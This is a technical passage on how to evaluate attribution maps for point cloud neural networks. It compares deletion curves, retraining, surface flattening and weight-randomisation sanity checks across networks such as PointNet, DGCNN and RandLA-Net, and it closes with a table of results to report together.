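The tester can rank the points once or recalculate the map after every deletion. In the six-point example, the points at 0.2 and 0.8 become critical once the end points are deleted, so a recalculated critical-point map reaches 0.72, as the norm does. Recalculation turns a map of actual contributions into a ranking by potential contribution. However, the curve then describes a series of maps, and the user sees only the first.

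When points have the same score, deleting them in file order is harmless if the file is in random order. If farthest-point sampling produced the file, the first points are spread over the whole object, and deleting them has a quite different effect from deleting a random selection. Breaking ties at random and averaging over several draws avoids this problem. Every method must also delete the same number of points at each step. Otherwise, a method that gives each cluster a single score may delete 60 points at a step where another deletes 51.

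Tan and Kotthaus delete points, since PointNet and similar networks accept clouds of any size. They argue that replacing values with zeros, as people do with images, leaves an outline that a network can still use. If the network needs a fixed number of points, the tester can replace the deleted points with copies of the surviving ones. The copies never change the maximum that PointNet takes over the points, but in DGCNN they take up places among a point's nearest neighbours, and average pooling counts them twice. The other common solution is to move the unwanted points to the centre, but Zheng and colleagues checked this with only 100 points at a time, and a curve that runs to 90% removal moves 921 points.

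**Accuracy or agreement.** If the network misclassified the complete object, deleting the points that caused the mistake may correct it. A map that ranks those points highly has correctly explained the predicted class, but the resulting rise in accuracy counts against it. Measuring how often the network keeps its original prediction avoids this problem.

### Highest scores first, on four networks

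Levi and Gilboa deleted between 10% and 90% of the points. The areas under the resulting curves can be used to compare six maps with a random order, and a lower area is better.

| | PointNet | RPC | GDANet | DGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 68.65 | 66.12 | 59.43 | 55.60 |
| Critical points | 64.08 | 61.93 | 57.85 | 51.66 |
| LIME, 1,024 clusters | 63.67 | 62.22 | 56.02 | 52.97 |
| Gradients | 61.95 | 59.71 | 54.43 | 50.64 |
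| Integrated Gradients | 59.51 | 56.63 | 48.65 | 41.38 |
| LIME, 128 clusters | 50.68 | 47.22 | 43.52 | 34.80 |
| Pre-pooling norm | 39.20 | 43.57 | 40.00 | 41.05 |

The norm does best on three networks, with a very large lead on PointNet. On DGCNN, LIME with 128 clusters beats it by more than six points and Integrated Gradients almost matches it. This fits the earlier argument that the norm is less dependable when points exchange information, although the norm still does best on GDANet, which also uses neighbouring points.

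The random row shows that areas are not directly comparable between networks. Random deletion removes the same number of points whatever the network, but the area is 13 lower for DGCNN than for PointNet. DGCNN builds its features from neighbouring points, which are further away in a thinned-out cloud than in training. An area of 41 is therefore a much smaller improvement over chance on DGCNN, where random deletion gives 56, than it would be on PointNet.

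The result for the critical points is the most instructive, because we know that these points alone determine the basic PointNet's output. Yet deleting them first gives an area less than five points below that of random deletion. Levi and Gilboa attribute this to ties, since the order is random once the critical points are gone. (It is also random among the critical points, because they all score 1.) Redundancy must be part of the reason too, since PointNet loses little accuracy without its critical points. Deleting the highest-scoring points first measures how hard a group of points is to replace, and the points that produced the original output can be very easy to replace, so a poor curve doesn't show that a map of actual contributions is wrong.

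Of the two LIME rows, the one with larger clusters has the better result, but cluster size may not be the reason. Levi and Gilboa report about 50 seconds per cloud with 128 clusters and about half a second with 1,024, so the second version presumably used far fewer perturbed clouds, and its poor result may come from noise.

### Deleting 500 points from DGCNN

Li and colleagues report DGCNN's accuracy after deleting the 500 highest-scoring of 1,024 points, along with the time each method takes per cloud.

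| Map | Accuracy left | Seconds per cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map of Zheng and colleagues, one pass | 89.87% | 0.05 |
| The same, 20 iterations | 79.86% | 0.85 |
| Critical Points++ | 75.08% | 0.01 |
| InfoCons, one pass | 73.50% | 0.01 |
| InfoCons, 10 iterations | 69.08% | 0.17 |
| LIME, 100 perturbed clouds | 67.99% | 0.54 |
| InfoCons, 20 iterations | 63.70% | 0.29 |
| LIME, 1,000 perturbed clouds | 45.22% | 4.54 |

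A DGCNN trained for another experiment reached 92.30% on complete clouds, so deleting half the points in the order of a one-pass saliency map seems to barely reduce accuracy. Recalculating the scores over 20 iterations as points are removed lowers accuracy by another ten percentage points. For InfoCons, which learns a mask over the network's features, using 20 iterations also increases the accuracy drop by about ten percentage points. Comparing one method's one-pass result with another's recalculated result would therefore introduce a bias about as large as the differences that researchers want to measure in many papers.

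Critical Points++, which here ranks points by their average feature before pooling, does nearly as well as one-pass InfoCons. Their accuracies differ by only 1.6 percentage points, and each has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points with 2,468 test clouds. LIME's lead is clear and agrees with Levi and Gilboa's finding on the same network. It also depends on how many perturbed clouds LIME uses, since using ten times as many improves its result by 23 percentage points.

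Comparing methods after removing a single fixed number of points can hide changes in their ranking. Li and colleagues note that their method may not beat the saliency map when they remove only a few points, because the saliency map uses the true label. Their method does better than the saliency map when they remove more. A full curve of results against the number of points removed would show where the ranking changes.

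### Deleting from both ends of an event stream

Event cameras record changes in brightness at individual pixels instead of taking whole pictures. Each event has a position, a time and a polarity (brighter or darker), so a recording is a set of points in space and time that PointNet can process. In *VGER*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested attribution maps on such recordings by deleting events in order of score, both from the highest down and from the lowest up. They used three datasets, of hand gestures, handwritten digits and everyday objects, with three networks: PointNet, PointNet++ and EventMamba, which is designed for events. They deleted exactly the same number of events for every attribution method at each of 21 shares from 0 to 100%.

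Their baseline is the saliency map of Zheng and colleagues with time as a third coordinate. Their method, VGER, combines this map with two other signals. One is how much the loss rises when all events in a small block of space and time are moved to the centre. The other depends on each event's rank within its block and time interval, and on how crowded the block is. The areas below are averages over the nine combinations of dataset and network.

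| | Highest first (lower is better) | Lowest first (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.4977 | 0.4977 | 0 |
| Adapted saliency map | 0.4368 | 0.4934 | 0.0566 |
| VGER | 0.3836 | 0.5404 | 0.1568 |

The saliency map looks useful if judged only by the events it ranks highest. It does slightly worse than chance at identifying events that are safe to delete, so compressing a recording by deleting the events the map ranks lowest would be no better than deleting events at random.

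A likely reason is that the map's scores are signed. A negative score means that moving the event towards the centre should lower the loss. Ranking from lowest to highest puts these events before those with a score of zero. In a max-pooling network without alignment networks, an event with a non-zero gradient supplies a maximum, so the deletion starts with events that the network uses. Ranking by absolute value would put the zeros at the bottom, as a test of unimportant events requires. Jiang and colleagues don't report this variant.

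VGER beats the saliency map in all nine combinations, whether the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring events are removed first, but the margins vary a lot. With EventMamba on gestures, the high-first area falls from 0.5765 for the saliency map to 0.4429 for VGER, while with PointNet++ on everyday objects it only falls from 0.0817 to 0.0799. In the PointNet++ case, even deleting the least important events first leaves an area below 0.1, and we can't tell from the areas alone whether the network already performed poorly on the full input or fails as soon as any events are removed.

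There are two reasons for caution about VGER's lead. Jiang and colleagues chose the weights of its three signals separately for some of the combinations, while the baseline has no such weights. The crowding term also lowers the scores of events in dense blocks, regardless of how the network uses them, so deleting from the low end thins out the crowded parts first. That would preserve the overall shape and might help any classifier. In an ablation on one of the nine combinations, the block signal mainly improved results at the high end, while the third signal, which includes the crowding term, improved them at the low end.

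### Comparing positive and negative scores

Tan and Kotthaus handle signs by making two curves. They delete the points with positive scores in one, those with negative scores in the other, and the same number of random points in a third. After subtracting the random curve from the other two, they calculate the plausibility score

p̄ = −average of ρ(S_pos − S_rdm, S_neg − S_rdm)

where each S is the series of class scores along one curve, ρ is the correlation coefficient, and the average is over clouds. If deleting positive points lowers the class score whenever deleting negative points raises it, ρ is −1 and the plausibility is 1. They tested five methods on 1,000 ModelNet40 clouds with PointNet.

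| | Top 15% of points | Top 30% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.622 | 0.531 | 0.372 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.484 | 0.366 | 0.236 |
| Kernel SHAP | −0.205 | −0.257 | −0.256 |
| Gradients | −0.574 | −0.569 | −0.672 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.741 | −0.695 | −0.623 |

(Guided Backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.)

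A map whose signs mean nothing scores below zero on this measure, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean that the signs are reversed. For such a map, all three curves fall in the same way apart from random fluctuations a, b and c, and the formula correlates a − c with b − c. Because both differences contain c, their correlation is 0.5 if the fluctuations are independent and equally large, which makes the plausibility −0.5. By that standard, plain gradients on PointNet are close to uninformative about sign, and Kernel SHAP is somewhat better than chance. Using a separate random curve for each difference would make the chance score zero.

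The score also ignores the size of the effects. Two curves that move apart slightly at every step can get the same score as two that move apart by half the class score. The score is most useful when shown with the curves.

### Missing information or a strange cloud

Li and colleagues raise the main objection to these tests while reporting their own results. Accuracy may fall sharply because deleting points in certain places can "push the point cloud off the data manifold", meaning that it no longer resembles any real object. PointNet was trained on whole aeroplanes, so an aeroplane that loses both wings might look more like a bottle than like any aeroplane in the training data. Part of the fall in accuracy then happens because the network has never been trained on such a shape.

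Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a trained network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered pictures reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed to classify them was still there. About five sixths of the fall came from the unfamiliar appearance of the pictures.

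Nobody has published the same comparison for attribution on point clouds, where the effect of random deletion may well be smaller. Levi and Gilboa don't state whether they divided their areas by the width of the range, 0.8. If they didn't, PointNet's average accuracy under random deletion was about 86%. Random deletion thins a cloud but keeps its shape, and PointNet tolerates that. A random-order baseline therefore doesn't measure how deleting whole wings or legs affects PointNet.

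The objection also affects the ranking of methods, because some of them calculate their scores by deleting points, as the test does. LIME is one of these, so its scores include any oddity in how the network reacts to holes, and deleting points in that order brings the oddity out again. LIME's lead on DGCNN may partly show that it predicts the network's behaviour on damaged clouds very well, which may not be what a user wants to know.

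### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The tester deletes the top-scoring share from every training and test example, trains a new network from scratch on what remains, and measures its accuracy. Damaged examples are no longer unfamiliar, because the new network has seen only such examples. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks per setting to average out chance, for a total of 1,350 networks across 18 methods, five shares and three datasets. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random order. Two methods that combine many noisy maps did much better, one by averaging their squares and the other by taking their variance, while ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map.

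For point clouds, the computing time depends mostly on the attribution method. The tester needs maps for the training clouds too, and at 50 seconds per cloud, LIME would take about a week for all 12,311 shapes in ModelNet40.

Retraining means that the test no longer evaluates the network the attribution map was computed for. *GANMEX* (2020) criticises ROAR for measuring a series of retrained models, which makes it more a test of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset than of whether it explains the original network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model is a different one, but reply that if accuracy falls, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original too.

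Their own demonstration shows that the two questions can have very different answers. They made artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a least-squares model. Then they deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the order were good. With retraining, it didn't fall until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone and they began deleting the informative ones. They take this as proof that retraining gives the right answer.

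But all 16 features also contain the same random noise, and a least-squares model uses the 12 uninformative ones to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. The fitted model did depend on them, so the quick fall was correct for that model. The retrained model cancelled the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another. Both results are therefore correct, but the one with retraining is about the data and the original one is about the model.

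Redundancy is a further problem. Hooker and colleagues warn that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information has been removed. Point clouds contain a lot of redundant information, so PointNet's accuracy curve after retraining could stay almost flat over much of its range, which would make it hard to tell a good map from a poor one.

### Flattening instead of deleting

Chen, Wu and colleagues keep all the points and remove the features of the shape instead. They reason that a moved point is still part of the cloud and still contributes to some surface, so the only neutral surface is one without edges or corners. Their algorithm fits a plane to each point's neighbours and moves the point towards it, then moves the point in the opposite direction to stop the object from shrinking. It repeats this 80 times with a growing neighbourhood, and a closed surface gradually becomes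 a sphere.

The paper "deletes" the top-scoring 5% of points by flattening the surface there. In the reverse test, called insertion, the whole shape starts out flattened and the top-scoring points get their original shape back first. If the map is good, the class score should rise quickly. The paper compares its own map, which is optimised for this kind of flattening, with the saliency map of Zheng and colleagues on the PointConv network. The numbers are average class scores along the curve.

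| | Saliency map | Map optimised for flattening |
|---|---|---|
| Flattening, highest first (lower is better) | 0.2597 | 0.2214 |
| Deleting points, highest first (lower is better) | 0.2793 | 0.4073 |
| Restoring curvature, highest first (higher is better) | 0.4219 | 0.4502 |
| Restoring points, highest first (higher is better) | 0.4976 | 0.5215 |

In the first two rows, each method does best on the test that matches how it calculates its scores, and the difference under point deletion is large. A removal curve is therefore close to meaningless without a description of how the points were removed. The optimised map does best in both of the last two rows, including the one where the test doesn't match how its scores are calculated, so these rows are more informative. Chen, Wu and colleagues suggest that the optimised map highlights whole surfaces, while the saliency map concentrates on edges.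 Restoring the edges of a bookshelf gives a rectangular frame, which could also belong to a wardrobe or a dresser.

Flattening doesn't fully answer the objection either, because half-flattened chairs, like chairs with holes, aren't in the training set. Chen, Wu and colleagues move the points through intermediate shapes because, they say, pushing them straight to the sphere can create sharp structures the network has never seen. They leave the search for better "non-informative" clouds to later work. The method also has nothing to remove from a flat region, so it can't test whether the network relies on one.

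No way of removing a point is neutral, so the best a tester can do is use at least two ways and check whether the ranking of attribution methods stays the same. Deletion and flattening are a good pair because they damage a cloud in very different ways.

### What a good curve implies about the three requirements

Smoothing an attribution map can improve its curve without making the map more faithful. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps for images and ran ROAR on the results. Blurring uses only the finished map, so it can't add information about the network. The maps blurred with a Gaussian filter still did better in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant of ROAR. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) describes a similar case on small photographs,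 where smoothing one method's maps made it perform as well as two methods that had smoother maps and had been slightly ahead.

The shape of the deleted regions seems to explain this. Song and colleagues deleted half of each picture in a set of bird photographs, without using an attribution map. Retrained networks reached 70.99% accuracy when the deleted pixels were scattered, but only 28.15% when they formed a single rectangle. A network can use neighbouring pixels in place of a missing one, but deleting a rectangle removes those neighbours too.

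Neighbouring points can do the same, so smooth maps of point clouds probably have the same advantage. This could explain some of the norm's lead on PointNet, since the norm's map is smooth and the critical-point map is scattered. A tester can check this by adding a second baseline that deletes points in the order of a smooth random map, like those in the resampling test, and so removes random patches instead of random points. If deleting patches gives an area of 60 and deleting scattered points gives 69, a smooth map has to beat 60. No published point cloud comparison includes such a baseline.

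The curve reveals almost nothing about **stability**. If a map ranks a chair's left legs first in one sample and its right legs first in the next, accuracy may fall equally fast in both cases, and the average over thousands of clouds may look excellent. To test stability by deletion, the tester can transfer the scores from one sample to another and delete points in the transferred order. In the six-point example, the norms transferred to the second sample rank 0.1 and 0.9 first, and deleting those points lowers the output from 1.62 to 0.98. The second sample's own norms do the same. If the transferred order works as well as a map's own, the differences between the two maps have little effect on the network's output. If it works no better than chance, the good curve came from details of one particular sample.

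Variance among unimportant points affects the curve, but the area under the curve combines this effect with all the others. A method can get a low area by ranking the right points first, even if it orders the rest at random. To isolate the effect, the tester can start by deleting all the critical points for every method, and then follow each method's own order. In the six-point example, the area is then 0.72 for the norm and 0.93 on average for the critical-point map, and the whole difference comes from how they rank the four middle points. With a PointNet, this would remove 30 to 40% of the points before the comparison began, so the strange-cloud problem is worst where this test is most useful.

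Removing the lowest-scoring points first can reveal gross errors in the ranking. Li and colleagues tested eight networks by deleting the points that Critical Points++ ranked least important. Accuracy dropped rapidly on PointNet++, which showed them that the ranking was wrong for that network.

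## Maps that pass the tests without describing the model

A map can do well on every test so far without using the network. In the six-point example, one such map scores each point by its distance from the centre of the segment, x = 0.5. The scores are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and this map equals or beats the pre-pooling norm on every measure.

| | Pre-pooling norm | Distance from the centre |
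|---|---|---|
| Mean change in score on the second sample | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Largest slope, scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Moran's I | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Variance of the four middle points, as a share of the whole map's | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Area under the removal curve, highest first | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The removal curves are identical because both maps rank the points in the same order. With d as the distance from the centre, x² + (1 − x)² = 0.5 + 2d², so the norm always rises with distance. The rankings agree by coincidence, because these two features are largest at the ends. If the model's only feature were 4x(1 − x), the points at 0.4 and 0.6 would matter most, but the distance map would rank them last. The distance map's stability, smoothness and variance would stay the same, because none of them involves the network. Only the removal curve would reveal the wrong ranking, since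 the output would still be 0.96 after the first four deletions.

The norm of a real network may also follow distance. PointNet's point-wise layers multiply by weights, add biases and replace negative values with zero. If the biases are zero, moving a point twice as far from the origin along the same line doubles all its features, so the norm is proportional to distance along that line, whatever the weights are. Biases are often zero or small before training, so an untrained network can give a norm map that looks like a map of distance, although batch normalization can disturb this pattern. A tester has to measure how far training moves the norm away from the distance pattern.

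### A classifier that uses half the features

If the classifier now uses only the first feature, the output is the largest x², and the point at x = 0 no longer has any influence. Its gradient falls from 2 to 0, and deleting the point doesn't change the output. Its pre-pooling norm is still 1, tied for the highest in the cloud, because the norm is computed before the classifier runs.

The removal curve shows this only partly. Deleting two points at a time in the order of the norm gives an area of 0.44, compared with 0.55 for a random order and 0.29 for the correct right-to-left order. A tester who compares the norm only with random deletion would see a clear improvement and miss that one of its two top points is irrelevant.

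Li and colleagues raise this objection against all scores based on pooling. They want a map to explain, for example, why a network confuses a plant with a flower pot. The confusion depends on how the classifier weighs the features of the pot against those of the leaves, and a score calculated before the classifier can't include that weighting.

Grad-CAM, the image method mentioned earlier, offers a fairly cheap repair. It averages the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature over all positions, uses these averages to weight the features, and sets negative totals to zero. Under max-pooling, only one point per feature has a non-zero gradient. In the notation used for the norm, with N points, the score just before pooling is therefore

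score(i) = max(0, (1/N) · Σₖ (∂Y/∂gₖ) · φₖ(i))

The score is the norm divided by six when the six-point model uses both features. When the model uses only the first feature, the score is x²/6, which ranks the points correctly. The gradients only have to pass back through the classifier, so they take little extra computation.

### Where a score may ignore the classifier

The plain norm is good enough for some purposes, and speed is one reason to use it. Levi and Gilboa found it 2,000 times faster than gradients on PointNet, but their time for the norm excludes running the network. A robot that has to classify each scan anyway can get the norm with almost no extra computation. The speedup is smaller for someone who runs the network only to obtain a map. In Li and colleagues' timings on DGCNN, which include running the network, scoring by features takes about a fifth as long as the one-pass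 saliency map.

The other reason is that some networks have no classes, and so no class score to differentiate. Levi and Gilboa computed norms for two networks trained without labels, one to complete hidden parts of shapes and the other to match clouds to images. A user who asks which parts of a shape produce strong features doesn't need a class score.

Levi and Gilboa also compared three networks by calculating the share of a cloud's total norm that fell on stray points. Networks with a higher share were less accurate. GDANet reached 74.3% accuracy, RPC 72.6% and DGCNN 70.5%. A map of distance would give every network the same share on the same clouds, so the differences in share show that the norm depends on the network. The link to accuracy is less certain, since three networks could show this pattern by chance. In a second comparison, on real scans of chairs, the accuracies were 43.59%,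 41.03% and 38.46%. These match 17, 16 and 15 out of 39, so the networks may differ by only one or two chairs.

### Why the saliency map favours corners

Moving a point to the centre of a cloud may add a contribution to the network's output as well as remove one. Zheng and colleagues treat the centre as uninformative because, once the clouds are aligned, it lies in the same place for every object. But a position that all objects share can still push the network towards a class, as it did when PointNet classified a collapsed cloud as a guitar. With 4x(1 − x) as a third feature, the six-point model's output is 2.96. Deleting the point at 0 lowers the output to 2.60, but moving that point to 0.5 lowers it only to 2.64, because the moved point sets a new maximum for the third feature.

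Because the formula weights by squared distance, a map can highlight corners even when the gradient contains no information. If the slopes of the loss were pure noise with the same spread everywhere, a point at distance 0.5 would still have a larger absolute score than one at distance 0.1 in 97% of draws.

The map picks out similar corners in four different networks, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that its explanations don't depend on the model. But all four networks may rely on corners. Zheng and colleagues found that deleting the points that mattered most to PointNet also considerably lowered the accuracy of PointNet++ and DGCNN. They present this as evidence that their method generalises. It shows that the deleted points matter to other networks, but not whether the map would have looked different for a network that used other points. A tester can check that by computing the map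 for a network that has learned nothing.

### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues developed this check for images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the weights of the output layer with random numbers, recalculated the map and compared it with the original. Then they randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights were left. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. A map that hardly changes can't help anyone find a fault in the trained weights.

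Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation between signed scores before and after randomization fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the correlation between absolute scores stayed high and the object's outline remained visible. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the input's shape still appears in the map.

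In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. If a map is the same for both networks, it can't be describing anything the normally trained one learned about how objects relate to their labels.

For a PointNet without alignment networks, some of the results follow from the architecture. The table gives the rank correlation between the original map and the map after randomisation.

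| Map | Classifier randomised | All layers randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre | 1 | 1 |
| Pre-pooling norm | 1 | has to be measured |
| Critical points | 1 | has to be measured |
| Gradient sizes | up to about 0.95 | has to be measured |
| Random scores | about 0 | about 0 |

The first column shows which scores ignore the classifier, and the second shows which maps ignore the network. If randomising the six-point model turned its features into x and 2x, the norm would become 3x, which has a rank correlation of 0 with the original norm. The distance map's rank correlation with its original would still be 1.

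The 0.95 for gradients is a trap. Non-critical points have zero gradient whatever the classifier does, so they stay tied at the bottom. If a share q of the points is critical and randomisation completely reshuffles their order, the rank correlation over the whole cloud is still

(1 − q) / (1 − q + q²/3)

If a third of the points are critical, as in the PointNet that Chen and colleagues measured, the correlation is 0.95. The gradient map would seem to fail even though its order among the critical points had changed completely. The correlation over the critical points alone would be about zero, so the tester should report that figure too.

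### What a randomisation test can't rank

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives a general version of this warning. The layers below the randomised ones stay intact. If they don't respond to part of the input, that part can't affect the output however the layers above are randomised, so a faithful map should keep giving it a low score. Binder and colleagues recommend restricting the comparison to inputs that the intact layers do respond to.

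Skip connections cause a similar problem because they carry information past the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores were clearly correlated with the original ones, so a good map should have changed only a little. PointMLP and other point networks also have skip connections, so tests on them should report the change in the network's outputs alongside the change in the map.

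Noise distorts the randomisation test in the other direction, because a method that returns fresh random scores gets the best possible result and noisy gradients get some of the same advantage. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third gradient method under randomisation, but clearly better than all three when Binder and colleagues covered the highest-scoring regions with blurred patches. They conclude that randomisation can show whether the weights affect a map, but can't rank the methods that pass. Since random scores would also have low similarity after randomisation, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes too far when it takes low similarity as a sign that its maps highlight "what the model sees".

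Binder and colleagues also prove a result that partly supports scoring points by the size of their features. They consider a unit with random weights that receives two equal-sized groups of non-negative features, with every feature in one group at least five times as large as every feature in the other. If the large features make a positive contribution, the chance that the small ones contribute more is at most about 6%. With 100 times as many small features as large ones, that chance can reach 35%. Large features therefore tend to matter whatever classifier receives them. In PointNet, however, the classifier receives only the pooled maxima, so this argument doesn't extend to the non-critical points, whose features never reach the classifier.

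Binder and colleagues suggest randomising from the first layer upwards instead. This avoids part of the difficulty because it destroys the strong features straight away. It is also more useful for testing the pre-pooling norm, since randomising from the top can't affect the norm until it reaches the layers below the pooling step.

### Changing the class and comparing with geometry

A quicker check, which leaves the network unchanged, is to correlate the map for the predicted class with the map for the runner-up. The norm, the critical points and the distance map give a correlation of exactly 1, because their calculation doesn't use the class. No particular lower value is correct, since two classes can share parts, as a bench and a sofa both have a seat. If one class in the six-point model depends on the first feature and another on the second, the gradient map has its only non-zero score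 at x = 1 for one class and at x = 0 for the other.

The maps should start from the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients are equal and opposite, and a map of gradient sizes is identical for both. With 40 classes, the maps for two of them are nearly identical if those two share nearly all the probability.

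Distance from the centre, curvature and local point density are good candidates for a point cloud equivalent of the edge detector. A high correlation between an attribution map and one of these measures is ambiguous, because the map may reflect only the input's geometry or the network may have learned to rely on features such as sharp edges. The randomisation test can distinguish these cases by repeating the comparison on an untrained network. If the correlation with curvature is 0.8 for both the trained and untrained networks, the method or the architecture is responsible. If it drops to 0.1 without training, the network has learned to use curvature. The geometric maps should also go through the removal test, because an attribution method that does no better than distance from the centre is of little use.

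### A test on street scans

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both randomisation tests from image classifiers to object detectors. Ciprián-Sánchez, Burmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Integrated Gradients-Based Saliency Maps for 3D Point Cloud*, adapted the tests to networks that label every point in a scene. They used RandLA-Net, a network designed for large point clouds, and scans of Paris streets containing 60 million points. They thinned the scans, cut them into overlapping spheres with a radius of 6 metres, and kept 4,096 random points from each sphere. Each point had coordinates, a colour, a surface direction and a curvature.

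A separate map for every labelled point would have been unmanageable, so they explained the average probability of a class over all points in the sphere. They did this for buildings, vegetation and road markings, with three baselines for Integrated Gradients:

- random points and feature values within the sphere,
- a random cloud adjusted over 100 rounds to make the network as uncertain as possible, and
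- zeros for every coordinate and feature.

They then compared the maps with those from a randomly initialised network and a network trained on shuffled labels. The table gives the range of rank correlations over the nine combinations of class and baseline.

| | Signed scores | Absolute scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | −0.04 to 0.13 | −0.24 to 0.19 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.01 to 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.11 |

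Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients responds to both the weights and the labels, and the low correlations support this. Even the absolute scores changed, unlike in Adebayo and colleagues' image tests. One likely reason is that few values in a street scan are zero, whereas the image scores were most stable for digits on an empty background, where zero inputs get zero attribution.

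They also read the very low p-values as support, but these only show that the correlations aren't exactly zero. Correlations with random maps had a standard deviation of 0.0004, which implies millions of points, and with that many points even a correlation of 0.002 is statistically significant. The size of the correlation matters instead. The two largest, 0.19 for buildings and −0.24 for road markings, both involve absolute scores and the zero baseline. We can't tell whether they are accidents, because there is only one score per combination and no repeats with other random weights.

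The same study shows that passing the tests guarantees little. The signed scores passed both tests, yet removing the points with the highest signed scores raised the average probability of the class, while removing those with the highest absolute scores lowered it. Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues infer that the method found influential points but often got the direction of their influence wrong. All three baselines also passed, although they produced visibly different maps and different removal curves.

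### How the requirements trade off

Because the spheres overlapped, many points received several scores. An earlier method kept only the last score, but Ciprián-Sánchez and colleagues averaged them, which gave clearer maps and better removal results. Each sphere contains a new random selection of points, so the average depends less on any one selection. They acknowledge that combining scores also loses detail, as averaging usually does.

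Smoothness limits how much scores can vary within a region. If scores change by at most L per unit of distance, and a region is D across, the scores within it differ by at most L · D and their variance is at most (L · D)²/4. The four middle points of the example lie in a region 0.6 across, and their norms have a variance of 0.0064, which requires a slope of at least 0.27. The norm's largest slope is 1.6, so a much smoother map could separate these points equally well.

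Averaging each norm with its neighbours once halves the largest slope to 0.8 and leaves the variance of the middle points at 0.0064. A second round lowers the slope to 0.44 but cuts the variance to 0.0020, which reduces the differences a user would need to rank the unimportant points.

By contrast, finer scores can show differences within a cluster, but they are noisier relative to their size. Suppose LIME gives a cluster a score of 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. If the tester splits the cluster into four equally important parts, each should score about 0.1, while the noise stays roughly the same. Each score is then only twice the noise, instead of eight times. Noise falls with the square root of the number of perturbed clouds, so restoring the old ratio takes 16 times as many clouds.

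No single number can therefore stand for the quality of a map. The table lists the results to report together.

| Result to report | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Agreement between repeated runs and after reordering the points | Noise in the method, or dependence on the order of the file |
| Agreement between samples, compared with smooth random maps | A map that describes one draw of points |
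| Smoothness at a stated distance, before any interpolation or blurring | Isolated jumps, or smoothness added afterwards |
| Share of zeros and ties, and repeatable variance among low scores | Flat regions, or noise that looks like detail |
| Removal curves for two ways of removing points, with random points and random patches as baselines | A ranking unrelated to the output |
| Correlation with distance, curvature and density, and removal curves for those maps | A map of the object's shape |
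| Correlation after randomising the classifier, then the whole network, with the change in output | A map that ignores the classifier or the training |
| Correlation between the maps for two classes | The same explanation for every class |
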